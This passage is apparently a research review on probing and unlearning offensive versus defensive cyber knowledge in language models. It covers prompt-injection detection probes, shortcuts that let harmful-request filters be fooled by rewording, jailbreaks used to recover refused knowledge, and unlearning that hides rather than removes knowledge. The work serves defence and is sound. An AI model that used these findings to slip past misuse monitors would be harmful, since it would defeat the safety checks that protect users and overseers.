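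A probe uses whatever separates its training examples, which may not be the property the researcher cares about. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes for detecting instructions that an attacker hides in material an AI agent reads, such as an email. On the usual test, probes on six open-weight models scored 0.97 to 1.00. But a classifier given no activations, only seven numbers about position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts, scored 0.91 to 0.98. The usual test compares the moment of attack with other moments in the same conversation, and position and length are largely enough to tell them apart.

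Paired items remove such clues. Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with a "clean twin", the same moment in the same task without the hidden instructions, and with a look-alike that had the attack's formatting but a harmless message. The standard probes typically flagged 80% of the clean twins and 98% of the look-alikes as attacks. When they added examples of both to the training data and used a slightly different classifier, these figures fell to 17% and 11%. In applications new to it, the retrained probe also raised few false alarms, but it flagged only 58% of attacks that lacked the usual formatting, while the standard probe flagged 95%. For cyber knowledge, a good pair would be two requests in nearly the same words, one to exploit a flaw in a program and the other to fix it.

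The most obvious shortcut for a probe in this field is to rely on wording. Campbell and colleagues point out that a defender who asks how intruders keep their access to a machine may use the same words as an attacker. In most collections of requests, though, some words are much more common among either attackers' or defenders' requests. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects probes for harmful requests of all kinds, using seven open-weight models. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new items from the datasets they were trained on, but a classifier that only counted words and short phrases was also more than 95% accurate in most cases.

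Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful content of the requests but kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these requests as harmless. When they rephrased the same harmless content, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes also flagged as harmful 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as one about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

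Another check is to mask the words that reveal a text's topic. Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) did this in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, using summaries of scientific papers from six fields and masking the rarest words first. Most pairs of fields remained separable until the masking threshold reached 50% to 60%. Computer science and electrical engineering stopped being separable at 10%, where the example summary lost only one technical term. Offensive and defensive security are probably closer to each other than those two fields, so a probe that separates them could depend on very few words.

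The choice of test items matters as much as the wording. If a probe trains on some requests about a flaw and is tested on others about the same flaw, it may score well just by recognising the flaw. A stricter test leaves whole topics or datasets out of the training data. Wang and colleagues tested their probes on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests not used in training. The probes recognised at most 30.5% of the requests, and none with one model.

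A probe can also succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this, using probes that predict a word's part of speech. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained a second probe to predict those labels, which it can do well only by memorising which word has which label. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's "selectivity". A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real task and 71.2% on the random one, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points, so its high accuracy on the real task shows much less about the model. This is one reason to prefer linear probes.

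*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the design of Hewitt and Liang's random control task, in which a word such as "love" always has the same label, even though it can be a noun or a verb in real language. The ideal probe for such a task would only memorise each word's label, so the task is an odd comparison for one that depends on context.

Later researchers have designed random-label controls to test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses activations from different positions in a model's reasoning, where position alone might predict success. One of its controls therefore shuffles the real labels only among activations from the same position. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC on one model and 0.263 on another. For cyber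 knowledge, a researcher could shuffle the offensive and defensive labels within each pair.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the model encodes the property. This inference is unreliable if the two groups differ in wording, because a probe that only detects alarming words does well on the real labels and badly on random ones, which gives it high selectivity. Random labels reveal memorisation, but paired items and masking are needed to control for differences in wording.

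None of these checks shows that the model uses the direction the probe found. To test this, researchers change the activations along that direction and observe what the model does. Saglam and colleagues took the difference between a model's average activations on questions with and without an instruction to reason step by step. Adding this difference to the activations for a question made the model reason step by step without the instruction. A similar attempt with harmful and harmless requests produced gibberish, so a direction can separate two groups well and still be a poor means of controlling the model.

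### Vulnerable and patched code

The most careful security probes compare vulnerable code with its patched version, and patches provide ready-made pairs for this comparison. Attackers and defenders both need to recognise a flaw, so these probes test whether models represent the knowledge the two sides share, rather than comparing offence with defence.

Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, examined eight open-weight models with 6.7 to 15 billion weights. They used three datasets, with 423, 1,618 and 4,101 pairs of vulnerable and patched programs in C, a language in which memory errors are common. At each layer, they subtracted the average activations for the patched code from those for the vulnerable code to get a single "vulnerability direction". They then checked whether the vulnerable version lay further along this direction than its patch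 in pairs not used to calculate it.

The direction ordered 87% to 88% of pairs correctly at most layers of the model described in most detail, and 83% to 86% on average across the groups of models compared. Guessing would give 50%. A direction calculated from one type of flaw also worked on others. One calculated from buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, correctly ordered 83.9% of pairs involving leaked information. Results were weaker, at 70% to 75%, for injection flaws, in which a program treats a user's input as a command.

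When the researchers used a probe to label single pieces of code as vulnerable or safe, the AUROC peaked at only 0.648. Extending the earlier example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a program's subject matter also shifts its activations along d, by an amount that varies between programs. In one pair the shift is 0.5, so the vulnerable version scores 0.6 and the patched one 0.4. In another pair the shift is zero, and the scores are 0.1 and −0.1. Each vulnerable version scores above its own patch, but the patched program in the first pair scores above the vulnerable program in the second, so no single threshold classifies all four correctly.

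Melo and colleagues conclude that the models encode vulnerability mainly as a relation between two versions of a program, and much less as a fixed property of one. The weak result on single programs did not appear to be due to the linear probe, because a small neural network did no better, peaking at 0.635 to 0.644. The models did represent what kind of flaw a program contained, and probes that distinguished one type of flaw from another had a median AUROC of 0.877.

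Every pair consists of code before and after a fix, so the direction may succeed on pairs partly by reflecting what edits to code have in common, whatever their purpose. Testing this would require similar pairs in which programmers tidied up code without fixing a flaw, but the only such dataset the researchers mention has 16 examples and is in a different language. Length may also have helped, since vulnerable versions were 20% longer on average in one dataset. Correcting for length hardly changed the results for single programs, which peaked at 0.64 to 0.66, but the strong results were for pairs.

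A second experiment with pairs used a harder test and found a weaker effect. In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, Wiryadi (2026) trained one linear probe for each of five open-weight models on Python functions (self-contained pieces of a program) that covered four types of flaw. The probes scored 0.77 to 0.85 on other functions with the same types of flaw. Wiryadi then tested them on 147 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities of other types, with no project's code in both the training and test sets. The probes ranked the vulnerable function above its fix in 61% to 67% of cases.

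The two experiments differ in programming language, data and method, so no single cause clearly explains the gap between 87% and 61–67%. Unfamiliar types of flaw probably explain only part of it, because Melo and colleagues' direction transferred well between types. In both experiments, the models' activations contained some information about vulnerability that wasn't specific to one type of flaw.

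Wiryadi also asked the same models directly whether each function was vulnerable. In 72% to 97% of cases, a model gave the same answer for the vulnerable function and its fix. The probabilities behind the answers were more informative, especially when the model reasoned first. The probe beat the probabilities obtained after reasoning by a clear statistical margin in only one of the five models. A model's written answers can thus understate what its activations contain, so a model that stops answering questions about flaws after an attempt to remove that knowledge may still represent them.

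A developer could not safely delete the vulnerability direction as offensive knowledge, because defenders need that knowledge too. Neither experiment tested whether the models use the direction when they write exploits or patches.

### Malicious packages

Malware is more clearly offensive than vulnerable code, which programmers usually write by accident. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Which Neurons Detect Malicious Code?*, looked for the neurons that three open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters use to recognise malware. They used 1,500 malicious and 1,500 harmless packages from the public repository where Python programmers share code.

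Unlike the vulnerability studies, they also tested whether the models used the information found in their activations. They identified neurons that seemed to help or hinder detection, then amplified the helpful ones and suppressed the others, which could raise a model's accuracy. Doing the reverse made the model give nearly the same answer for every package. These effects varied a lot in size and consistency between models, and each model represented the task differently, so a list of neurons to edit in one model would be little help with another.

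Dao and colleagues suggest that such findings could guide selective unlearning. But the skill they located, detecting malware, is defensive, and the experiment does not show whether the same neurons help a model write malware. Deleting them would damage detection either way, and would damage the ability to write malware only if both skills depend on them. Some of these neurons may also mainly control whether the model answers "malicious" or "harmless", which would explain why changing them pushed every answer the same way.

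### Harmful and harmless prompts

Far more researchers have probed requests than code, mostly to build filters against misuse. Saglam and colleagues' experiments with 11 open-weight models appear to favour clean separation. In the two strongest cases, Mistral Small 3 and Llama 3.1 8B, a flat boundary at the final layer divided all 15 pairs of scientific fields without error. No pair could be divided without error in GPT-2, the smallest model. With roughly 14,000 to 20,000 summaries per field and at most 5,120 dimensions, the error-free separation was not simply a result of having too few examples. Separability depended on the size of the model, so results from small models may not hold for larger ones.

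The researchers then studied safety using about 260,000 harmful and harmless prompts. Both kinds included direct requests and requests wrapped in a story or another misleading frame. Direct harmful and direct harmless requests formed well-separated clusters in all the chat models they tested. Among the framed prompts, harmful ones overlapped with harmless ones in the same style. A small neural network trained on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B still separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.98.

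Such figures can depend heavily on the harmless examples used for comparison. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, June 2026) measured the uncertainty of three open-weight models' next-token predictions at each point in a prompt and calculated how consistently it rose or fell, without training a probe. This score distinguished harmful prompts from ordinary harmless ones with an average AUROC of 0.941 for Llama, 0.941 for Qwen and 0.759 for Gemma. When the harmless prompts were written to resemble harmful ones, the averages fell to 0.348, 0.347 and 0.436.

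All three are below 0.5, so the score tended to rank the harmless look-alikes as more harmful than the harmful prompts. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that it captured how people write such prompts, not whether the prompts are harmful. Their score is much cruder than a linear probe, which can combine thousands of numbers, so its failure does not show that a good probe would fail too. But testing the score only against ordinary prompts would not have revealed the problem.

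Differences in whether probes were trained on difficult examples seem to explain some of the disagreement in this literature. Wang and colleagues' probes were trained to separate harmful requests from ordinary instructions, and they failed on HarmBench. Saglam and colleagues' classifier was trained on many harmless prompts that looked harmful, and it blocked nearly all direct harmful requests in tests that included HarmBench. The comparison is not exact, because the classifier was also larger and non-linear, but it fits Kale and Vishwanath's finding that changing the training data removed most false alarms. For cyber, the difficult harmless examples are defensive requests, and few general datasets contain many of them.

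### Probing offence against defence

The closest published test is in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their harmless examples included "hard negatives", which are legitimate security requests that resemble attacks. These included requests for security reviews of code, requests from students on training platforms, and questions about past incidents, such as how intruders exploited a software flaw in the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. Security experts chose and labelled both the hard negatives and the attack requests.

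The researchers compared a basic linear probe with more complex probes, which can give more weight to the most suspicious parts of a text, and with Gemini models that they simply asked to classify each request. The error rates on short requests were as follows:

| Classifier | Legitimate security requests flagged | Attack requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 11.4% | 13.7% |
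| Complex probe chosen by the researchers | 6.7% | 8.6% |
| Complex probe designed with an AI system | 5.4% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 14.1% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked directly | 6.7% | 16.0% |

Even the linear probe classified most requests of both kinds correctly, so Gemini's activations largely distinguish attack requests from similar defensive ones. Attacks are harder to separate from legitimate security requests than from ordinary programming. The linear probe flagged 11.4% of legitimate security requests, but only about 1% of ordinary coding requests. The exact rates depend on the threshold, which the researchers set by weighting a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

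The linear probe did much worse when the form of the input changed. It missed 63.3% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 99.1% of those embedded in very long prompts. The long prompts contained whole collections of code, so averaging over every token would have diluted the few that revealed the attack. A different way of combining the linear probe's scores cut these misses to 5.4% and 1.7%, but it flagged 75.4% of legitimate security conversations. These failures may be due more to how the probe combines tokens than to whether the model represents the difference between attacks and legitimate security work.

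The study does not settle whether offensive and defensive knowledge are entangled, mainly because its labels describe what the user is asking for rather than what the model must know to answer. Explaining how intruders got into Equifax requires knowing how the attack worked, but the request is labeled harmless because the user wants to understand a past event. A request to carry out a similar attack would require many of the same facts but be labeled harmful. A probe could therefore separate the two requests perfectly even if the model used the same knowledge to answer both. The requests are also not matched in topic and wording. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment because Gemini is a closed model.

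No published experiment appears to probe offensive against defensive knowledge in an open-weight model with paired items, held-out topics and a test of whether the model uses the direction the probe finds. Researchers could build one from existing methods by writing an offensive and a defensive request about each flaw, keeping some flaws and programs only for testing, and comparing the probe with a classifier trained only on the requests' words. If the probe did clearly better, that would show that the model represents a request's offensive or defensive purpose beyond its vocabulary.

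Researchers could study the knowledge itself by training probes to predict facts instead of a request's purpose. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) used jailbreaks to obtain answers that a model normally refuses to give, then trained linear probes to predict those answers from the model's activations on an innocuous prompt. A cyber version could record activations while a model processes purely defensive text about a flaw, and test whether a probe can predict what an attacker could do with that flaw. If it could, the model would be representing offensive facts while processing defensive text, even if another probe perfectly separated offensive from defensive requests.

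Only deleting these directions and measuring which skills get worse could then show whether they were labels like d or held knowledge that the model needs to write exploits.

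## Measuring overlap and testing whether it causes damage

A probe can separate two kinds of text perfectly even when they share most of their internal structure. To estimate how much they share, researchers compare whole groups of activations, such as a model's activations on offensive texts and its activations on defensive texts. Several measures exist, and they can give conflicting results for the same model. Even a reliable measure would not show whether overlap makes removing knowledge more harmful. Testing that requires varying the overlap and then removing some knowledge. Wybitul and colleagues did this in September 2026 by removing biology knowledge, and they say nobody had tested the idea directly before.

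### Four measures of overlap

The Variance Entanglement Score (VES) compares how widely each group is spread with how far apart the groups are. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, proposed it for comparing a forget set, the material a model should lose, with a retain set, the material it should keep:

VES = (V_F + V_R) / (½ (‖μ_F − μ‖² + ‖μ_R − μ‖²))

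Here μ_F and μ_R are the average activations of the forget and retain sets, and μ is the average over all texts. V_F and V_R are the average squared distances of each set's activations from that set's average. A higher score means more entanglement.

Suppose each activation consists of only two numbers. Two defensive texts lie at (0, 1) and (0, −1), and two offensive texts lie at (4, 1) and (4, −1). Every text is 1 away from its group's average, so the numerator is 1 + 1 = 2. The overall average is (2, 0), and its squared distance from each group's average is 4, so the denominator is also 4 and the VES is 0.5. If the offensive texts were at (2, 1) and (2, −1) instead, the denominator would shrink to 1 and the VES would rise to 2.

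VES can be low even when the two groups share a lot. In this example, the texts within each group differ only in their second number. If that number encodes which flaw a text is about, both groups store the information in the same direction, and erasing it would harm both. VES can also be high when the groups share little. If the offensive texts are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and the defensive ones at (0, 1) and (0, −1), both groups have the same average, so the VES is infinite, although the groups vary in perpendicular directions.

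Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a similarity score for each pair of texts, usually e^(−distance²/2σ²), where distance is measured between their activations. The score is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as the distance grows, at a rate set by σ. MMD² is the average similarity within one group, plus the average within the other, minus twice the average between them. It can detect differences between groups that have the same average activation, but the result depends on σ. MMD also levels off when the groups are far apart, because the similarity between them is close to zero.

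The Wasserstein distance is based on the least movement needed to turn one group of points into the other. On a line, this means sorting both groups and matching them in order. For example, turning 0 and 2 into 1 and 5 means moving 0 to 1 and 2 to 5, for an average squared movement of (1 + 9)/2 = 5. The distance is hard to estimate reliably in 1,024 dimensions, so the sliced version projects the points onto many random lines and averages the squared distances. A random line captures, on average, only 1/1,024 of the squared length of any shift, so a difference confined to one direction has little effect on the result, even if a probe could use it to classify every text correctly.

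Principal angles compare directions instead of positions. The researcher subtracts each group's average and finds the directions in which its texts vary most, perhaps the top 50, which span a subspace. The smallest principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already chosen. For example, a floor and a ramp that rises at 60° have principal angles of 0° and 60°, because they share the direction that runs across the ramp. To calculate the angles, the researcher writes each subspace as a matrix, Q_A or Q_B, whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors that span it. The cosines of the angles are the singular values of Q_AᵀQ_B.

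The average squared cosine of the principal angles summarises the overlap. It is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625 for the floor and ramp, and about 0.05 for two random 50-dimensional subspaces in 1,024 dimensions. Principal angles ignore where the groups are centred, so they miss a direction that only distinguishes offensive texts from defensive ones. They also give directions with little variation the same weight as those with a lot, and they depend on how many directions the researcher keeps.

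The table applies all four measures to the two small arrangements above, with σ = 1 for MMD.

| Measure | Offensive (4, ±1), defensive (0, ±1) | Offensive (±1, 0), defensive (0, ±1) |
|---|---|---|
| VES (higher means more entangled) | 0.5 | Infinite |
| MMD² (higher means less entangled) | 1.13 | 0.40 |
| Squared sliced Wasserstein distance (higher means less entangled) | 8 | 0.36 |
| Principal angle (larger means less entangled) | 0° | 90° |

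The arrangement on the left is less entangled by VES, MMD and sliced Wasserstein, but its principal angle is 0°, which means complete overlap. Principal angles are the better guide to whether erasing the directions used by offensive texts would harm defensive texts. The other measures are more informative about whether an unlearning method could recognise offensive texts and act only on them.

All four measures depend on the layer and texts the researcher chooses. Any two groups of English texts share grammar and common words, so an overlap figure for cyber knowledge needs a baseline, such as the overlap between offensive texts and recipes. None of them shows that the model uses the structure the groups share.

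### Early evidence that overlap makes removal harder

Zhao and colleagues tested their entanglement score on image classifiers. They made forget sets of 3,000 images from one collection of photographs, with average scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. Every unlearning method they tried did worse at high entanglement than at low. The effect was largest for methods that train the model to mislabel the images it should forget, probably because this also changes its labels for similar images. But the sets contained different images, chosen by their distance from the average activations, so they may also have differed in how typical their images were. Zhao and colleagues separately found that images a model has memorised are harder to unlearn.

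Unlearning in language models seems to damage closely related knowledge first. *TOFU* (2024) tests unlearning on facts about invented authors. When researchers made Llama-2-7B forget some of these authors, its knowledge of the other invented authors fell sharply, while its knowledge of real authors fell less.

Entanglement can also make removal easier if a fact shares structure with other facts the developer wants to remove. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) measured how strongly facts were connected inside several models. Before unlearning, the models recalled well-connected facts more easily, with average correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After unlearning by gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the unwanted text badly, the best-connected facts were the least likely to survive. This reversal appeared in all eight combinations of model and subject, although the correlations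 were weak, at −0.14 to −0.25. The proposed explanation is that each training step damages structure many of the targeted facts share. Under another unlearning method, well-connected facts remained easier to recall.

The damage from removing a cyber skill would therefore depend on which other skills share its structure. If writing exploits mostly shares structure with other attack skills, a developer might remove them together quite easily, but if it mostly shares structure with patching, removing it would do much more damage to defensive ability.

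### How Selective Gradient Masking separates knowledge

To isolate the effect of entanglement, Wybitul and colleagues kept the data and the unlearning methods the same and varied only the model. They used Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which trains a small part of a network to specialise in one subject. SGTM is related to GRAM but reserves part of the existing network instead of adding modules.

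In ordinary training, a model first predicts the next token of a text (the forward pass). The training program then calculates how a small change to each weight would alter the error (the backward pass). It uses these figures, called gradients, to adjust the weights. SGTM reserves some weights in every layer for biology. In this experiment, the reserved weights in each layer were those of one of its 32 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 64 of its 4,096 neurons.

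SGTM uses the whole network to predict biology text but sets the gradients of the unreserved weights to zero, so only the reserved weights learn from that text. For a random 10% of the other text, SGTM switches off the reserved weights during the forward pass, so the rest of the network has to learn to predict that text without them. The remaining 90% trains all the weights as usual.

SGTM removes a capability by deleting the reserved part after training. Wybitul and colleagues left that part in place because they wanted models that retained biology knowledge but stored it more separately.

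Six models were trained on about 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, of which biology articles made up 3.7%. One model had only ordinary training, another had only SGTM, and the other four switched from ordinary training to SGTM for the last 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the steps. Mixing the two kinds of step throughout training would have separated biology strongly even with little SGTM, because once the reserved part of the model begins to specialise, it also absorbs biology from text that SGTM does not direct to it.

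The researchers then compared final-layer activations, averaged over each text's tokens, using VES, MMD and sliced Wasserstein. On all three measures, biology became more separate from other subjects as the share of SGTM increased. The largest change came between 40% and 60%, dividing the six models into three with less separation and three with more.

Biology also moved away from related subjects (medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science), but only about two-thirds as much as from unrelated ones such as history and culture. As a check, Wybitul and colleagues compared the related subjects with the unrelated ones, which SGTM had treated alike. These moved apart too, but only a quarter to a third as much as biology and the unrelated subjects did. The researchers suspect that articles on the related subjects contain some unlabelled biology.

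### Removing biology from the six models

The researchers applied three unlearning methods to every model, without using information about how it had been trained. Weighted gradient ascent trains the model to predict biology text worse and unrelated text better, concentrating on biology tokens that the model predicts confidently. Weight divergence regularisation trains only on unrelated text, but pushes the weights away from their starting values. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the activations for biology text at one layer towards random directions, and keeps those for unrelated text near their original values. None of the methods trained on the related subjects, which the researchers used only to check for damage.

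Stronger unlearning usually causes more damage, so a fair comparison must hold the amount of forgetting constant. The researchers tried four to six settings per method, with five runs each. They compared the damage at the point where each model's average error on biology had risen by 0.4. If the error uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the model then gives the correct next token about two-thirds of its former probability. The table shows how much less damage the most separated models suffered than the model with ordinary training.

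| Unlearning method | Damage to unrelated subjects | Damage to related subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| Weight divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times lower, with overlapping error ranges | Slightly lower, with overlapping error ranges |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear pattern |

The best evidence that entanglement matters is that separation helped under three methods that work in very different ways. Under weighted gradient ascent, the results split the models into the same two groups as the overlap measures did. The match was less exact under RMU, where the model with 20% SGTM did about as well as the most separated models.

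RMU caused so little damage overall that it was hard to rank the models by their losses in related subjects. Low damage does not prove that a method cleanly removed the target knowledge. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that most of the methods they tested on cyber knowledge appear to hide it rather than remove it.

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that SGTM may change more than entanglement. It concentrates knowledge of biology in a known part of the network, and the location of knowledge may affect unlearning independently of how much structure it shares with other knowledge. SGTM also trains the rest of the network to work without that part, which could make the model less sensitive to damage there. Although the researchers repeated each unlearning run, they trained only one model for each level of SGTM, so some differences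 between models may be due to chance.

All three overlap measures respond to the distance between groups, so they would also show more separation if SGTM mainly strengthened the signal that marks a text as biology. An unlearning method could then target biology texts more easily without affecting others, even if the knowledge still shared many directions. Principal angles would help to distinguish this explanation from a reduction in shared directions.

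A developer mainly wants to know whether removing offensive cyber knowledge harms defensive knowledge, so the results on related subjects are more relevant than those on history and culture. The evidence for related subjects is clear under only one of the three methods. Exploits and patches for the same flaw are also probably closer to each other than biology is to chemistry. Models with 254 million weights are too small for realistic security work, so the experiment could measure only how well they predicted text, not whether they kept useful skills.

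### Shared features for flawed code

Overlap measures give an amount of sharing without identifying what the two groups share. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to split a model's activations into more meaningful parts. It learns a long list of directions, called features, and approximates each set of activations h as a sum:

h ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

Here v₁ is the direction of the first feature, f₁ is its strength in this text, and b is a constant. Training rewards an accurate sum but penalises using many features at once, so only a few are active for each token. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts in which it is strongest.

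In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) used an autoencoder with about 16,000 features on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model. One feature associated with running code had a strength of 150 to 180 when the model wrote vulnerable code, whether or not a warning such as "do not use" accompanied it, and below 20 when the model wrote secure code. Of the 47 highly active features Enkhbayar started with, 11, including this one, passed a statistical test designed to screen out false discoveries.

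In both conditions of Enkhbayar's experiment, the model produced the flawed code, with a warning added in one of them. The experiment shows that a warning hardly changes how the model represents the code. It doesn't establish Enkhbayar's conclusion that models use the same features to describe a flaw as to produce it. To test that, a researcher would have to compare the code with prose about the flaw that contains no code.

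A linear probe trained on the code without warnings also recognised the code with warnings, with complete confidence. But when the model made a conversational remark before writing flawed code, the probe's score dropped to about 0.10, lower than its score for some secure code.

Enkhbayar's training experiment did include prose descriptions. Enkhbayar fine-tuned another small model, Llama-3.2-3B, on different kinds of text, then asked it for ordinary programs, such as ones that query a database. Without fine-tuning, 16.7% of its programs contained the flaws. The rate rose to 83.3% after training on flawed code, 76.7% on flawed code with warnings and 33.3% on descriptions alone. This suggests that descriptions alone can teach some of the unwanted behaviour, but the sample may be small. All the rates are multiples of one in thirty, and if each comes from 30 programs, descriptions raised the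 number of flawed ones only from five to ten, which could easily be chance.

A feature can also be active without the model depending on it. When Enkhbayar held four of the features at zero while the model was writing, 88% of its programs were still flawed. Fine-tuning the model with those features held at zero reduced the rate to 0%, with a modest loss of general programming ability. Enkhbayar infers that the model spreads the behaviour across many features, so others compensate when a few are missing. The main text reports no comparison in which random features were held at zero, so the extra fine-tuning may also have caused the drop.

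### Neurons with one main job

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders partly because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The standard explanation, called superposition, is that a network that represents more concepts than it has neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. If so, offensive knowledge might share neurons with almost any subject, and removing it could do unpredictable damage.

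Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, challenges this picture. Cammarata examined the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", and estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% are not yet understood. The estimate is preliminary and depends on how many weak activations one counts and what qualifies as a single job. For GPT-2 XL, an older model, the figure was about 70% in a random sample of 500 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

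In a related study that Anthropic published in November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

A neuron with a single, easily described function can still be used for very different subjects. In one of their examples, the same neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Deleting that neuron to remove knowledge of the tool could also damage the model's recall of a fact about the Bible.

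Cammarata's theory predicts that related concepts will often share neurons, and offence and defence are much more closely related than hacking tools and the Bible. During training, a neuron that detects one thing can come to detect similar things. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes Cammarata's explanation that such meanings share a neuron because they are similar "from the network's point of view". A neuron that detected only unchecked message lengths could be useful for exploiting Heartbleed, patching it or explaining it to students.

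Cammarata's and Enkhbayar's findings are compatible, because neurons may rarely mix unrelated concepts while offence and defence share many of the same neurons. If so, offensive knowledge would be easier to separate from knowledge of poetry than from knowledge of how to patch software. Even a skill such as staying hidden could be separated only if some neurons were used for nothing else.

Model size may affect how much offensive and defensive knowledge overlap. Cammarata trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as all cars instead of particular kinds. If the same is true of security concepts in language models, large models may separate attack from defence more finely than the 254-million-weight models that Wybitul and colleagues studied.

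But larger models also use more neurons per token. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a model with 35 billion weights raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same rise in error. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Removing a skill could therefore mean checking a very large number of neurons for defensive uses.

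Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a neuron's single job too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. In the Hindustan Times report, Nanda also raised a more basic worry that neurons with harmless meanings may do something harmful in combination. This applies to cyber knowledge too, because an exploit can combine steps that are each part of ordinary programming. A search for neurons with obviously offensive jobs would then miss much of the model's ability to attack.

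### A two-way test for cyber knowledge

A more direct test would suppress the features a model relies on for offence and measure its defensive skills, then suppress those it relies on for defence and measure its offensive skills. No published study appears to have done this. Each software flaw could supply two tasks, one to exploit it in a sealed test system and one to patch it. Researchers would use some flaws to choose the features and others to test the effects of suppressing them. They should rank features by how much each task depends on them, since Enkhbayar's experiment shows that strong activity alone doesn't establish that a task depends on a feature.

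Suppressing any large set of features may do some harm, so the test also needs random sets for comparison. Each random set should have the same number of features as the chosen set, drawn from the same layers and with similar typical activation strengths. Otherwise, suppressing the chosen features might do more damage simply because they are more active. Repeating the test with many random sets would show how much damage to expect by chance.

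Shone and Dunlap used a control of this kind on models that had undergone unlearning and scored badly on WMDP-Cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions used as a stand-in for hazardous cyber knowledge. In some of these models, restoring a small group of altered neurons brought back lost answers, while restoring random neurons had almost no effect, according to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026). This shows that the chosen neurons mattered for answering the questions, but not whether the model also needs them to patch flaws or detect intrusions.

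One way to score the two-way test is to calculate the spillover:

spillover = (loss in the other skill − random loss) / (loss in the targeted skill − random loss)

Suppose that suppressing offensive features reduces exploit success from 60% to 20% and patching success from 70% to 50%, while suppressing random features reduces each by 2 percentage points. The spillover from offence to defence is (20 − 2)/(40 − 2), or about 0.47. A value near 0 would mean defence was almost unaffected, and a value of 1 would mean both skills fell equally. If the targeted skill barely falls, as when Enkhbayar switched off features during writing, the result is uninformative because the intervention did not remove that skill.

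The spillover can differ between the two directions. Suppose writing exploits depends on 160 features and patching on 70, with 60 shared. Suppressing all the offensive features would remove 86% of those needed for patching, while suppressing all the defensive features would remove only 38% of those needed for exploits. The percentages differ because the shared features make up a larger part of what patching requires.

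A developer could instead suppress only the 100 features used for exploits but not for patches. This would leave patching intact in the example, but the model might still write exploits by using the 60 shared features and finding another way to do what the suppressed ones did. Researchers should therefore test suppressing both the full set of offensive features and the smaller set that defence does not use.

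The result also depends on how neurons are suppressed. Haider et al. (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, found that changing a neuron only when its activation was in the range linked to a particular concept did much less damage to other concepts than switching the neuron off completely. If offence and defence use different ranges of the same neurons, switching those neurons off would make the two seem harder to separate than they are.

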